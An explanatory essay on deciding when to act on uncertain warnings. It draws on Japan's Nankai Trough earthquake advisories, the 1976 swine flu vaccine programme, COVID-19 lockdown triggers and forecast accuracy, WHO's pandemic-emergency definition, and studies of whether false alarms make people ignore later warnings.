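The agency used the lower level for the first time on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. The government's guidelines put the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake within a week of such an event at about 0.4%, and officials and newspapers repeatedly described it as one in several hundred. For comparison, the government's long-term forecast is an 80% chance of a great Nankai Trough earthquake within 30 years. Spread evenly, that comes to about 0.1% a week, so the advisory meant that the danger was roughly four times greater than usual. (Geller rejects the long-term forecast too, since the earthquakes at Kobe in 1995 and Kumamoto in 2016 struck places that official maps had not rated as especially dangerous.)

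At a probability of 0.4%, about 249 advisories in 250 will be false alarms, so a precaution is worth taking only if it costs less than 1/250 of the harm it would prevent. Checking a torch is easily worthwhile. But some resorts closed their beaches, railways cancelled or slowed express trains, and shops sold out of water. It was the week of Obon, when many Japanese people travel to their home towns. In Kochi, on the island of Shikoku, people cancelled at least 9,400 hotel bookings, which cost the hotels about 140 million yen ($948,000), according to AFP's *Thousands cancel trips in Japan after megaquake alert* (2024).

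That is about $100 a person. If the lost revenue fairly measures the cost of a cancelled stay, cancelling was worthwhile only if it would spare the visitor at least $25,000 of harm, on average, in a great earthquake. That is plausible for a frail visitor in a beachfront hotel, who might not outrun a tsunami. It is less plausible for a healthy visitor on high ground, especially one whose own home was also in the danger zone.

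No larger earthquake followed, and the advisory ended after a week. Keeping quiet would also have been risky for officials. Prosecutors tried Italian scientists, for example, over reassurances given before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake.

### What people understood and did

University of Tokyo researchers surveyed people during the advisory. In the areas it covered, 30% thought a large earthquake was going to happen and another 45% expected a smaller one, despite the published odds. *2024年8月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報の効果*, Ohtani and Hayashi's study of the advisory's effects, asked a similar question a few days after the advisory ended. Only about 30% said they had put the chance of a large earthquake at 50% or more. People may have understood the notice better than the first survey suggests, but they may also have adjusted their memories after nothing happened.

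Ohtani and Hayashi also asked what people had done. These are the answers from seven prefectures, apart from following the news:

| Response | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Checked stocks of food or fuel | 26.5% |
| Checked emergency bag | 23.0% |
| Talked with family about what to do | 18.9% |
| Bought food or fuel | 14.5% |
| Checked that furniture was secure | 5.5% |
| Slept in a safer part of the home | 5.2% |
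| Did nothing at all | 24.7% |

The survey left out people who had not heard of the advisory, so the share of all residents who did nothing was probably higher. The advisory may still have had some lasting effect. The share of households with drinking water stored for a disaster rose from 53% to 65% in a year, though a deadly earthquake on the Noto peninsula in January 2024 may have caused part of that rise. About three-quarters of those surveyed wanted the agency to keep issuing such notices. But people said they would do less in response to the next one than they had said a year before, which might be an early sign of a cry-wolf effect.

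Much of the confusion came from the advice. The government announced that a catastrophe had become more likely and asked people to carry on as normal while rechecking their preparations. Ohtani and Hayashi quote a complaint that it was impossible to tell how worried to be. They point out that people who hear only "carry on as normal" can reasonably do nothing, and that people who have never prepared have nothing to recheck. They suggest asking people to prepare as much as they can without disrupting daily life. They would also replace the name "Megathrust Earthquake Attention", which sounds like a prediction, with one about preparation.

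This is a fair objection to the wording, but not to mild measures. An instruction such as "move your bed away from the bookcase tonight" is both precise and easy to follow. The low figures for furniture and sleeping places suggest that many people needed instructions that specific.

Local governments were just as unsure. The guidelines focused on the higher level and contained little about the lower one, so some places opened evacuation centres or cancelled events while others did not. In 2025 the government set out to revise the guidelines. The new version would list responses to the lower level for residents, companies and local authorities, on matters such as schools and public events. For the higher level, the government planned to advise municipalities to choose in advance which areas below sea level to evacuate for a week, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government to revise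 Nankai Trough quake guidelines to prevent confusion* (2025).

Japan has a similar notice for the area off its northern coast, near Hokkaido and Sanriku. The agency first issued it after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on 8 December 2025, and again after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake on 20 April 2026. The April advisory covered 182 municipalities in seven prefectures, from Hokkaido to Chiba, near Tokyo. Its request that residents be ready to evacuate immediately is clearer than a request to recheck their preparations. The government lifted the advisory after a week, but Jiji Press's *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* reports that officials still asked people to prepare for a possible megaquake.

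## Preparing and acting as separate steps: triggers in epidemic response

Mogi wanted a milder response to an uncertain earthquake warning. When a response takes months, officials can also start the slow part early and hold back the rest until the danger is clearer. In 1976 the American government could have done this with a new influenza vaccine, but it decided in a single step to make the vaccine and give it to the whole population.

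### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. Most had that winter's ordinary strain, but the Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that some had a virus resembling that of the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 50 million people. One recruit died. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that blood tests showed the virus had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. David Sencer was then CDC's director, and Donald Millar ran the vaccination programme. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus. But investigators found no cases outside the base, and the outbreak there ended by itself.

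CDC had to decide quickly about production. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs. They had just finished the next winter's supply and would normally have slaughtered the roosters, and restarting would then have taken several months. On 13 March Sencer sent the health secretary a memo recommending making enough vaccine for everyone and vaccinating everyone. He argued that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March.

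Children then turned out to need a second dose, and the manufacturers refused to release any vaccine until the government took on their liability for side effects. Vaccination began in October and reached 45 million people in ten weeks. By then doctors were finding more cases than expected of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials halted the programme on 16 December, and in ten months nobody had found swine flu spreading anywhere else.

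### Splitting the decision

Joseph Califano, health secretary under Ford's successor, asked Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, what had gone wrong. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) put the risk of death from the side effect at about one in two million, or some 20 deaths. They thought the larger mistake was to treat producing the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. Only production had a deadline in March. CDC could have ordered the vaccine then and made vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

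An example with invented numbers shows the value of separating preparation from action. Suppose that making the vaccine costs $100 million and giving it to everyone costs another $400 million, including the harm from side effects. Vaccinating before a pandemic arrives prevents $10 billion of harm, but waiting for a second outbreak reduces that to $6 billion. Assume that a second outbreak appears only if a pandemic is coming. The table shows the average net benefit of each policy, in millions of dollars.

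| Chance of a pandemic | Do nothing | Make vaccine, wait for a second outbreak | Make vaccine and give it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −44 | −400 |
| 5% | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 1,020 | 1,500 |

Making the vaccine but waiting to give it is the best policy when the chance of a pandemic is between about 2% and 9%. Above 9%, the harm from waiting outweighs the saving. A government that considers only a single programme of making and giving the vaccine would do nothing at 4%, when it should be stockpiling doses.

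Neustadt and Fineberg also wanted officials to publicly write down the assumptions behind a decision, so that others could check them later. Sencer's plan assumed, among other things, that one dose per person would be enough, that no new liability law would be needed, and that everyone could be vaccinated in three months. Nobody had listed these assumptions, so when one failed, nobody was obliged to reconsider the plan. They thought the best way to draw out assumptions was to ask experts for probabilities, because two experts who give different numbers have to explain why. But Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of having refused to give any. They thought the next best way was to ask the question that Russell Alexander, a member of CDC's advisory committee, had put to Sencer: what evidence would make us change course, and to what?

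The committee never answered the question. With an answer such as "if no other outbreak has appeared by September, store the vaccine," the months without another outbreak would have counted in the decision. Instead, Ford's advisers told him in the summer that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, which gave him no reason to stop.

Another member, Reuel Stallones, described the committee's reasoning as a table with four boxes, much like the forecasters' table of hits and misses. In this table, a vaccination programme was good for public health whether or not a pandemic came, so the only bad box was a pandemic without a programme. Because a false alarm does no harm in this table, the cost-loss rule gives a threshold of zero, and any chance of a pandemic is enough to justify vaccinating 220 million people.

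Sencer and Millar still defended the programme thirty years later. They wrote that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact, and that the $137 million it cost was tiny compared with the cost of a pandemic. They had feared that if they waited for the virus to spread, it would spread faster than any campaign could vaccinate people. Their argument about money is convincing for producing the vaccine but weaker for giving it to people, because vaccination also harmed some people's health and damaged CDC's reputation. They concede that starting to vaccinate on the evidence of Fort Dix alone is open to serious debate.

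Their worry about speed is harder to dismiss, because the trigger is safe only if the response is fast. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak. But at the pace of autumn 1976, vaccinating everyone would have taken about 49 weeks. People would surely have come forward faster if a deadly flu had been spreading, but nobody knows how much faster.

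### The World Health Organization's choice

The World Health Organization (WHO) called a meeting of influenza experts in Geneva two weeks after Ford's announcement. The experts recommended watching for further cases. For countries able to make a vaccine, the first option they listed was to store it in bulk. This advice was close to what Neustadt and Fineberg later proposed, and no pandemic came.

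Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best*, gives a less flattering account, based on drafts of the recommendation and interviews with participants. Most countries could not have copied the United States even if they had wanted to. Britain's main manufacturer made about a million doses a year and might have been able to make three million. The experts softened their description of the danger from one draft to the next, and their report emphasized an experiment in which six volunteers caught the virus and only one became even moderately ill. Donald Henderson, who led WHO's campaign against smallpox, later wrote that the decision might look sound but had been "borne of necessity".

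Dehner argues that the policy would have failed in a real pandemic. In 1957 and 1968, the epidemic peaked less than six months after the virus was discovered. WHO relied on a surveillance network with large gaps in poorer countries, so the signal to act might have come only once the virus was spreading widely. Countries that had stored vaccine would have struggled to distribute it in time, and those that had waited to start production would have had no chance of doing so. Walter Dowdle, a CDC virologist who helped write the recommendation, made the fair point that even poor surveillance should have picked up something by April if the virus was spreading. That was a reason to doubt that a pandemic was coming, but it would not have given countries more time to respond if one did.

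### How low an observed trigger has to be

Epidemics punish late triggers because they grow by multiplication. Let N be the number of patients in hospital when officials act, and D the number of days in which that number doubles. Without a response, the number after t days is

N × 2^(t/D)

Let T be the response time, so that the number goes on growing at the old rate for T days and then stops. Let K be the number of beds. The hospitals cope only if N × 2^(T/D) is no more than K, so officials have to act by the time the number of patients reaches

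N = K / 2^(T/D)

With 1,000 beds, a response time of 14 days and a doubling time of 7 days, there will be two more doublings after officials act. The trigger has to be 1,000 / 4, or 250 patients. This is how it changes with other values:

| Response time | Cases double every 3.5 days | Every 7 days | Every 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 250 | 500 | 707 |
| 14 days | 62 | 250 | 500 |
| 21 days | 15 | 125 | 353 |

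An official who closes the schools at 250 patients acts while three-quarters of the beds are empty. The official can count the 250 patients, but acts because of a forecast that the number will double twice more. If the true doubling time is five days, the hospitals will have about 1,740 patients two weeks later. If the outbreak was about to fade anyway, the closure is a false alarm. As with Svensson's interest-rate formula, the trigger is right only while the assumptions behind it hold. Officials who recalculated with a doubling time of five days would lower the trigger to 144.

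The response also takes longer than it appears to, because people who caught the virus before a lockdown keep arriving at hospitals after it starts, and the statistics lag too. England locked down on 5 November 2020. Two weeks later, the government's scientific advisers, SAGE, noted that the latest estimates of the epidemic's growth still did not fully reflect the lockdown (*Sixty-ninth SAGE meeting on Covid-19*, 2020).

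### Austin's hospital triggers

Austin, Texas, issued its first stay-at-home order on 24 March 2020, partly because of a projection described in *Impact of Social Distancing Measures on Coronavirus Disease Healthcare Demand*. In the model, a two-week delay brought the peak forward by four weeks and left too few intensive-care beds. When Texas relaxed its rules in May, the city needed a way to decide when to tighten them again.

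Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, worked out a lockdown trigger at the city's request. They based it on new hospital admissions per day, averaged over a week. Admissions rise before beds fill up, and they depend less than case counts do on how many people get tested. They then simulated 300 possible epidemics and looked for the trigger that needed the fewest days of lockdown while keeping the chance of running out of beds at 1% or less.

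The solution was to set the lockdown trigger at 80 hospital admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and at 215 after that. Austin could then expect 135 days of lockdown by September 2021. A trigger of 50 would have added more than 150 days of lockdown, even though hospitals were already safe at 80.

These numbers depended on people at high risk, such as the old, cutting their chance of infection by 95%. If they managed only 80%, the first trigger had to fall from 80 admissions to 30, the expected lockdown rose to about 350 days, and expected deaths rose from about 2,900 to 6,500. The result also depended on the goal Duque and colleagues chose, which was to use as little lockdown as possible while keeping hospitals from overflowing. If the goal had been to save as many lives as possible, the best policy in the model would have been to stay locked down for 555 days, with 81 deaths.

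The city adopted a version with several stages. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, compared a four-stage version with other rules in simulations of Austin from October 2020:

| Rule | Strictest stage begins at | Median days in strictest stage | Chance of too few intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
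| Optimised, two stages | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Based on France's rule | 60% of intensive-care beds occupied | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard Global Health Institute | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The French rule did worse than the optimised one on both counts. Intensive-care beds fill late, so by the time 60% are occupied there is little time left to act, and the lockdown that follows has to be longer. The difference between two and four stages supports Mogi's case for a middle level, since milder measures provided much of the benefit. Still, Yang and colleagues tested all the rules in the same model they had used to optimise their own, which gives theirs an advantage it might not have in a real epidemic.

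In October 2020 Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of the intensive-care beds available for COVID-19 from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The modellers therefore calculated lower triggers. City officials worried that a sudden change would damage public trust, so they announced the new triggers only when admissions began to climb. Austin entered the strictest stage on 23 December, and the number of patients in intensive care peaked on 12 January at just under 200.

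The old trigger would probably have come too late. A peak that close to the limit also shows how little margin a trigger set to minimise lockdown leaves. By March 2021 Austin's county had recorded 73 deaths per 100,000 people, against 161 in Texas as a whole and 120 in Houston's county. The triggers may have contributed to Austin's lower death rate, but the cities also differ in wealth, age and other ways, and the comparison does not separate these effects. Duque and colleagues had advised the city to let the triggers guide its decisions rather than dictate them, because an outbreak in one nursing home, for example, could push admissions over the threshold without any wider spread.

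### How far ahead forecasters could see

Austin could instead have used a forecast trigger and locked down when a model predicted that hospitals would fill. Whether that would have been wise depends on how far ahead the models were accurate, and the pandemic produced an unusually large record of their accuracy.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups and combined them. Estee Cramer and colleagues scored 27 of the models on their forecasts of deaths up to October 2021. About a third did no better than a baseline that carried the latest figure forward. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate, but forecast errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as those one week ahead.

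New cases were harder to predict than deaths. Velma Lopez of the CDC and her colleagues scored 9.7 million forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead. Each forecast came with a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. While cases were rising in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the ranges contained it less than half the time. A similar project in Europe found that combined forecasts of cases became less accurate with each additional week ahead, while those of deaths remained reliable up to four weeks ahead.

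Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next three weeks already have it, whereas future cases depend on whom people meet and what their governments do. For decisions about lockdowns, then, forecasts were useful for a few weeks ahead at best, and this range was shortest when an epidemic was taking off. That is barely longer than a lockdown takes to have an effect. It is far too short for ordering a vaccine or training intensive-care nurses, so a health ministry has to start those on much weaker evidence.

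### England in the autumn of 2020

On 21 September 2020 SAGE advised the British government to consider a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown to reduce infections early. The same day Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, showed the public a chart of what would happen if Britain's roughly 3,000 new cases a day doubled every week. There would be about 50,000 a day by mid-October, leading to more than 200 deaths a day by mid-November. He stressed that this was not a prediction. By mid-November about 400 people a day were dying, roughly twice his figure, although the chart had looked alarmist in mid-October, when reported cases were below 20,000 a day. Deaths were higher than those case counts suggested partly because testing had missed many infections.

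The prime minister, Boris Johnson, rejected the circuit breaker. He had already limited gatherings to six people, and in mid-October he put each area into one of three tiers of restrictions. On 31 October he announced a four-week lockdown, and Vallance showed more charts. One showed a winter scenario peaking at 4,000 deaths a day if nothing changed. The scenario was several weeks old, and its figure for the start of November was several times too high. Another chart showed that deaths might reach 1,500 a day by early December, a figure officials corrected to 1,000 a few days later. Britain's statistics regulator complained that the government had not published the data and assumptions in time for others to check them.

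The government had a better argument that did not depend on a winter scenario. Simon Stevens, the head of England's health service, said on 4 November that its hospitals had had about 2,000 COVID-19 patients at the start of October and now had almost 11,000. The number was doubling every two weeks, and one more doubling would take it past the spring peak of about 19,000. If that peak is taken as the capacity and three weeks as the response time, the formula gives a trigger of about 6,700 patients, which England had passed around 25 October. By this rough test, the lockdown came about ten days late.

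Because the circuit breaker would have come a month earlier than the formula required, the case for it rested on more than hospital capacity. Infections are also easier to bring down when there are fewer of them. If infections double every two weeks without a lockdown and halve every two weeks under one, a two-week circuit breaker leaves a quarter as many as there would otherwise have been. This delays the epidemic by four weeks but does not end it.

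Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her findings on these decisions in November 2025. Her overall verdict was "too little, too late", according to the inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). She noted that scientists had predicted a second wave from early in the pandemic. The inquiry's *Module 2 report* concludes that a circuit breaker in September could have made the November lockdown shorter and milder, and "might conceivably" have avoided it. In a passage reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), she criticises Johnson for repeatedly changing his mind and choosing restrictions that SAGE had warned were unlikely to work.

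The criticism of delay seems right, as does the cautious wording about avoiding the lockdown. Wales had its own circuit breaker from 23 October to 9 November and still had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations between August and December. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that Hallett attributed this partly to relaxing the rules too quickly afterwards. Scotland used strict local measures early and avoided a national lockdown that autumn. Hallett's view that England's milder measures were unlikely to work may be a little harsh, since SAGE's estimates of growth had started to fall before the lockdown could have had its full effect.

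Delay had done far more harm in the spring, when cases doubled every three or four days. Hallett found that locking down a week earlier in March 2020 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths, as NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025) reports. The figure comes from a model, but a number of that size is plausible because cases were doubling about twice a week.

### The definition of a pandemic emergency

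The International Health Regulations, the treaty under which WHO declares health emergencies, did not define a pandemic when COVID-19 appeared, as Think Global Health points out. WHO had already faced inquiries for calling the mild influenza of 2009 a pandemic. Governments amended the treaty in 2024, and since 19 September 2025 WHO's Director-General has been able to declare a *pandemic emergency*, a level above the existing "public health emergency of international concern".

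The definition of a pandemic emergency allows WHO to declare one on a forecast, before there is a pandemic. A disease qualifies if it "has, or is at high risk of having" wide spread to and within several countries; if it is overwhelming their health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so; and if it calls for a faster and better coordinated international response. But the treaty gives no probability for "high risk", and the declaration does not start any agreed action by itself, so it is closer to an official judgement than to a forecast trigger.

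WHO first had to apply the definition in 2026, to an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency on 17 May. According to WHO (2026), he was the first Director-General to do so before convening the usual committee of experts. He decided that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency, and the committee agreed two days later. China Daily (2026) reported that WHO rated the risk as high in the region but low for the world.

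WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the epidemic had grown to 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths in Congo by 2 December. The definition depends on spread between countries, so this growth does not show that the decision in May was wrong. Uganda had stopped its own outbreak by August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), and two of Congo's provinces still accounted for over 90% of new cases in late November.

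Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chairs an independent panel on pandemics, thinks any such declaration comes too late. Cullinan (2026), in *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’*, reports her argument about mpox, a viral disease known in Africa for more than 50 years. WHO declared an mpox emergency in 2022, and rich countries rolled out vaccines, but Congo, at the centre of the outbreak, had none. In 2023 cases there were rising and a new variant was spreading through sexual contact. The second declaration, which brought money and supplies, came only in August 2024. Clark wants governments to pay for local clinics and disease surveillance every year, whether or not an outbreak is forecast.

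## False alarms and whether people stop responding

Under the cost-loss rule, it is often worthwhile to act on forecasts that are usually wrong, as the shopkeeper found. A town that issues warnings on this basis relies on people to respond to the twentieth warning as readily as to the first.

The *cry-wolf effect* is a fall in people's response to warnings caused by earlier false alarms. Measuring it exactly would require knowing how the same people would have responded to the same warning after fewer false alarms. An empty evacuation centre isn't enough to show the effect, because people might have stayed at home anyway. A loss of trust in forecasters isn't enough either, because people who trust them less can still evacuate.

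Responding less can also be sensible. If only one in 50 siren warnings is correct, and responding is a tenth as bad as the harm it would prevent, people are better off ignoring them. Responding less does damage when people ignore warnings that are still worth acting on.

### What people count as false

At least four different things can look like a false alarm to someone who has just spent an hour in the cellar:

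| What happened | Example | How a forecaster would score it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseless alert | Software reports an earthquake in Nevada that never happened | An error, with no sound forecast behind it |
| Sound warning, no event | A storm looks likely to produce a tornado but doesn't | False alarm |
| Near miss | The tornado touches down just outside the warned area | False alarm |
| Area too wide | The tornado touches down in one corner of a warned county | Hit |

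Specialists use the terms differently. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note on warnings, uses "near miss" for an event that came without a warning and could have caused harm but didn't.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked 804 Americans what a false alarm was, in phone interviews held within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010 (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). About 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them accused forecasters of lying. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm. Most people would therefore call a sound warning false if no event followed, but many of them would not blame the forecaster.

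Warnings that cover too wide an area are harder to classify, because a tornado can hit the area and still miss most of the households in it. According to The Weather Network's *Why people ignore severe weather warnings (or do they?)*, a tornado hits less than 1% of the area under a warning, and about 70% of warnings are false alarms. A household that hears 100 warnings can therefore expect about 30 tornadoes somewhere in the warned areas and less than one at its own address. If forecasters cut the official false alarm ratio to 50%, the household would hardly notice. But people evidently don't count every warning as a false alarm when the tornado misses their home. When Trainor and colleagues asked how frequent false alarms were, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official ratio was above 50% in most of their areas.

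### Hurricanes and tornadoes

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered people to leave the coast for Hurricane Bertha and again for Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach outside shops. *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998) reports that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and that 76% had made the same choice both times. Asked about another hurricane, about a third said they would leave, 21% said they wouldn't, and 48% said it would depend. Of those who planned to stay, 81% had stayed for both storms, and only a few blamed false alarms.

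This is good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect, but not against a small one. Fran was the stronger storm, and more people might have left for it if Bertha had not been a false alarm. Officials also had little influence, since fewer than 2% of those who said their decision would depend on circumstances mentioned an order from the governor or local officials. Dow suspected that official warnings had lost credibility, but nobody had interviewed these residents before Bertha, so the survey can't show whether the false alarms were responsible.

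The most worrying evidence on tornadoes comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009). It compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, using a regression to allow for other differences. Raising the ratio by one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas, increased expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. Longer lead times reduced casualties by about as much, so Simmons and Sutter doubted that forecasters could save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

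These effects are large, but Simmons and Sutter didn't observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also have weaker houses or tornadoes that are harder to detect, and a regression can control only for measured differences.

Trainor and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by asking people what they had done in response to a recent tornado or warning. For each ten percentage points higher a county's actual false alarm ratio was, the odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering were about 39% lower. But people's own estimates of how often false alarms occurred didn't predict what they did, and were barely related to the actual ratio. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people from acting if people didn't notice them. The study also had only one ratio for each of its 17 counties,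 so some other difference between the counties might explain the result. Only 11% of the people in the phone sample took part.

A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, ran four online surveys of 4,162 people across the south-eastern United States in 2016. On average, people estimated that 39% of local warnings were false alarms, when the actual figure was about 87%. The actual false alarm ratio didn't predict whether people had acted on a past warning. People who gave higher estimates were slightly more likely to have acted, with odds about 8% higher for each additional ten percentage points.

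Some people may fail to shelter for reasons other than past false alarms. Two tornadoes in Georgia in January 2017 killed 16 people, 11 of them in two mobile-home parks without storm shelters. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 survivors and found that they had followed the threat closely and tried to respond, but that many had nowhere safe to go. The interviews could not include the people who died, whose experiences may have been different.

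### Experiments with false alarms

Researchers can avoid the problem of differences between counties by running an experiment in which people are randomly given different numbers of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had 354 psychology students decide each day whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting saved money on average when the chance of a freeze was above 20%. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), students given the usual advice saw 45 recommendations to salt, of which 29 (64%) were false alarms. Students given more cautious advice saw 56, of which 38 (68%) were false alarms.

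Students who got the more cautious advice trusted it less, followed it less often and earned less. Yet following all of it would have gained them $34,000, by spending $56,000 to avoid 18 penalties worth $90,000, almost as much as the $35,000 gain from following the usual advice. This is the harmful kind of cry-wolf effect, because students ignored advice that was still worth following, though LeClerc and Joslyn call the effect moderate.

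Adding the probability of a freeze to the forecast improved students' decisions more than reducing the false alarms did. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate*, looked more closely at why. Their students played 100 rounds of a game in which, in one version, they could pay 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. The chance of the loss averaged 50%, so without a forecast it was better not to pay. In any round where the chance was above 75%, it was better to pay, so a forecast of this kind worked like a warning. Each group had 30 students:

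| What students saw each round | Paid when they should have | Didn't pay when they shouldn't have |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 22% | 77% |
| Advice only | 62% | 86% |
| Probability only | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

The more often earlier forecasts had been wrong, the less willing students were to follow one that told them to depart from their usual choice. This effect was more than 50% stronger for students who saw only advice. Bolton and Katok suggest that plain advice sounds certain, so people lose more faith in it when it is wrong. Telling students beforehand how the advice was calculated did little to help.

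The relation between false alarms and response is not simple in every experiment. In the driving experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored warning sounds whether or not they were reliable.

Nautilus describes an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues that tested the effects of both false alarms and misses. People spent less on protection when forecasts of extreme seasons were prone to false alarms. When the forecasts were prone to misses, people spent more whether or not there was a warning, because they no longer trusted a forecast that all would be well. Forecasters can therefore also lose credibility by failing to warn, although in this game that loss made people more careful.

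### Alerts with no danger behind them

The town of Carnation, in Washington state, lies below a dam. In July 2020, a crew accidentally set off the dam's siren, and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. The roads filled with people trying to leave. Seven more false alarms followed over four years, and Nautilus reports that the mayor, who drives to the evacuation site when the siren sounds, has found nobody following him. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. This is the clearest case here of a public that stopped responding, although the evidence is anecdotal and people may have learned quickly that the later alarms were false.

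A single baseless alert seems to do much less damage. On 26 October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system misclassified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and sent the country's first public earthquake alert to more than a million people. For *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026) surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards, including some who had not received the alert. Most were still motivated to follow the official guidance, and they strongly supported warnings even for earthquakes too weak to do damage. But they were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts, which had become familiar after a year of war.

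This is among the best recent evidence, because who got the alert depended on where people happened to be. But it measures attitudes after one mistake, not what people did at the next alert. Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 drew more divided reactions. An employee sent it by mistake during a drill, and the state's emergency agency took 38 minutes to retract it (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019, *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*). Nautilus reports that in a later survey, at least one person said he could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

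### Why the results differ

Official false alarm ratios are a crude measure of what residents have experienced. Lim and colleagues surveyed people in counties that had received, on average, fewer than 13 tornado warnings in five years. One more tornado in such a county would have lowered its ratio by about eight percentage points, so much of the difference between counties was probably chance, which makes any real effect of false alarms harder to detect. Residents' own estimates may partly reflect how closely they follow the weather. People who follow it closely may notice more false alarms and also shelter more often, which could explain the correlation between the two in the south-eastern surveys.

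People's statements about what they will do are weaker evidence than what they did. After a false alarm, 58% of the people in those surveys said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, but 38% said they would second-guess it and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding. Looking for more information does little harm two days before a hurricane, but a tornado may leave little time for it. When the Georgia tornadoes struck, one town had received 19 minutes' official warning and the other had received none. People in Japan said after the 2024 Nankai Trough advisory that they would do less next time, but they may behave differently just after an earthquake.

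Evacuating for a hurricane costs a household $2,000–$5,000, according to a study cited in WVTF's *UVA hopes to improve hurricane evacuation orders* (2024), while sheltering from a tornado takes minutes. Dow's survey found little sign that false alarms put people off more for hurricanes, even though the difference in cost suggests they should. One likely reason is that people can watch a hurricane on television for days and see that it did hit someone. Residents of Carnation had only the siren to go on, so each false alarm gave them a reason to doubt it.

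### Which remedies have evidence behind them

*Stated probabilities* have the best support, from the two experiments with students. But in Bolton and Katok's game, students who saw only a probability were less likely to stay put when they should have than students who saw only advice. Showing students both kept most of the benefit of each, which suggests that an evacuation order should include the chance of a strike. None of these studies tested this in a real evacuation.

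There is a good argument for *narrower warning areas*, but no one has tested how they affect trust. In 2007 American forecasters began issuing tornado warnings for only the threatened part of a county. US rules now also require phone alerts to reach no more than about a tenth of a mile beyond the target area, according to *AWARE* (2025). Narrower warnings spare people from sheltering needlessly, which is worth doing even if it doesn't change how they respond next time. Trainor and colleagues did all their interviews after the 2007 change, so they can't show whether it made people more responsive.

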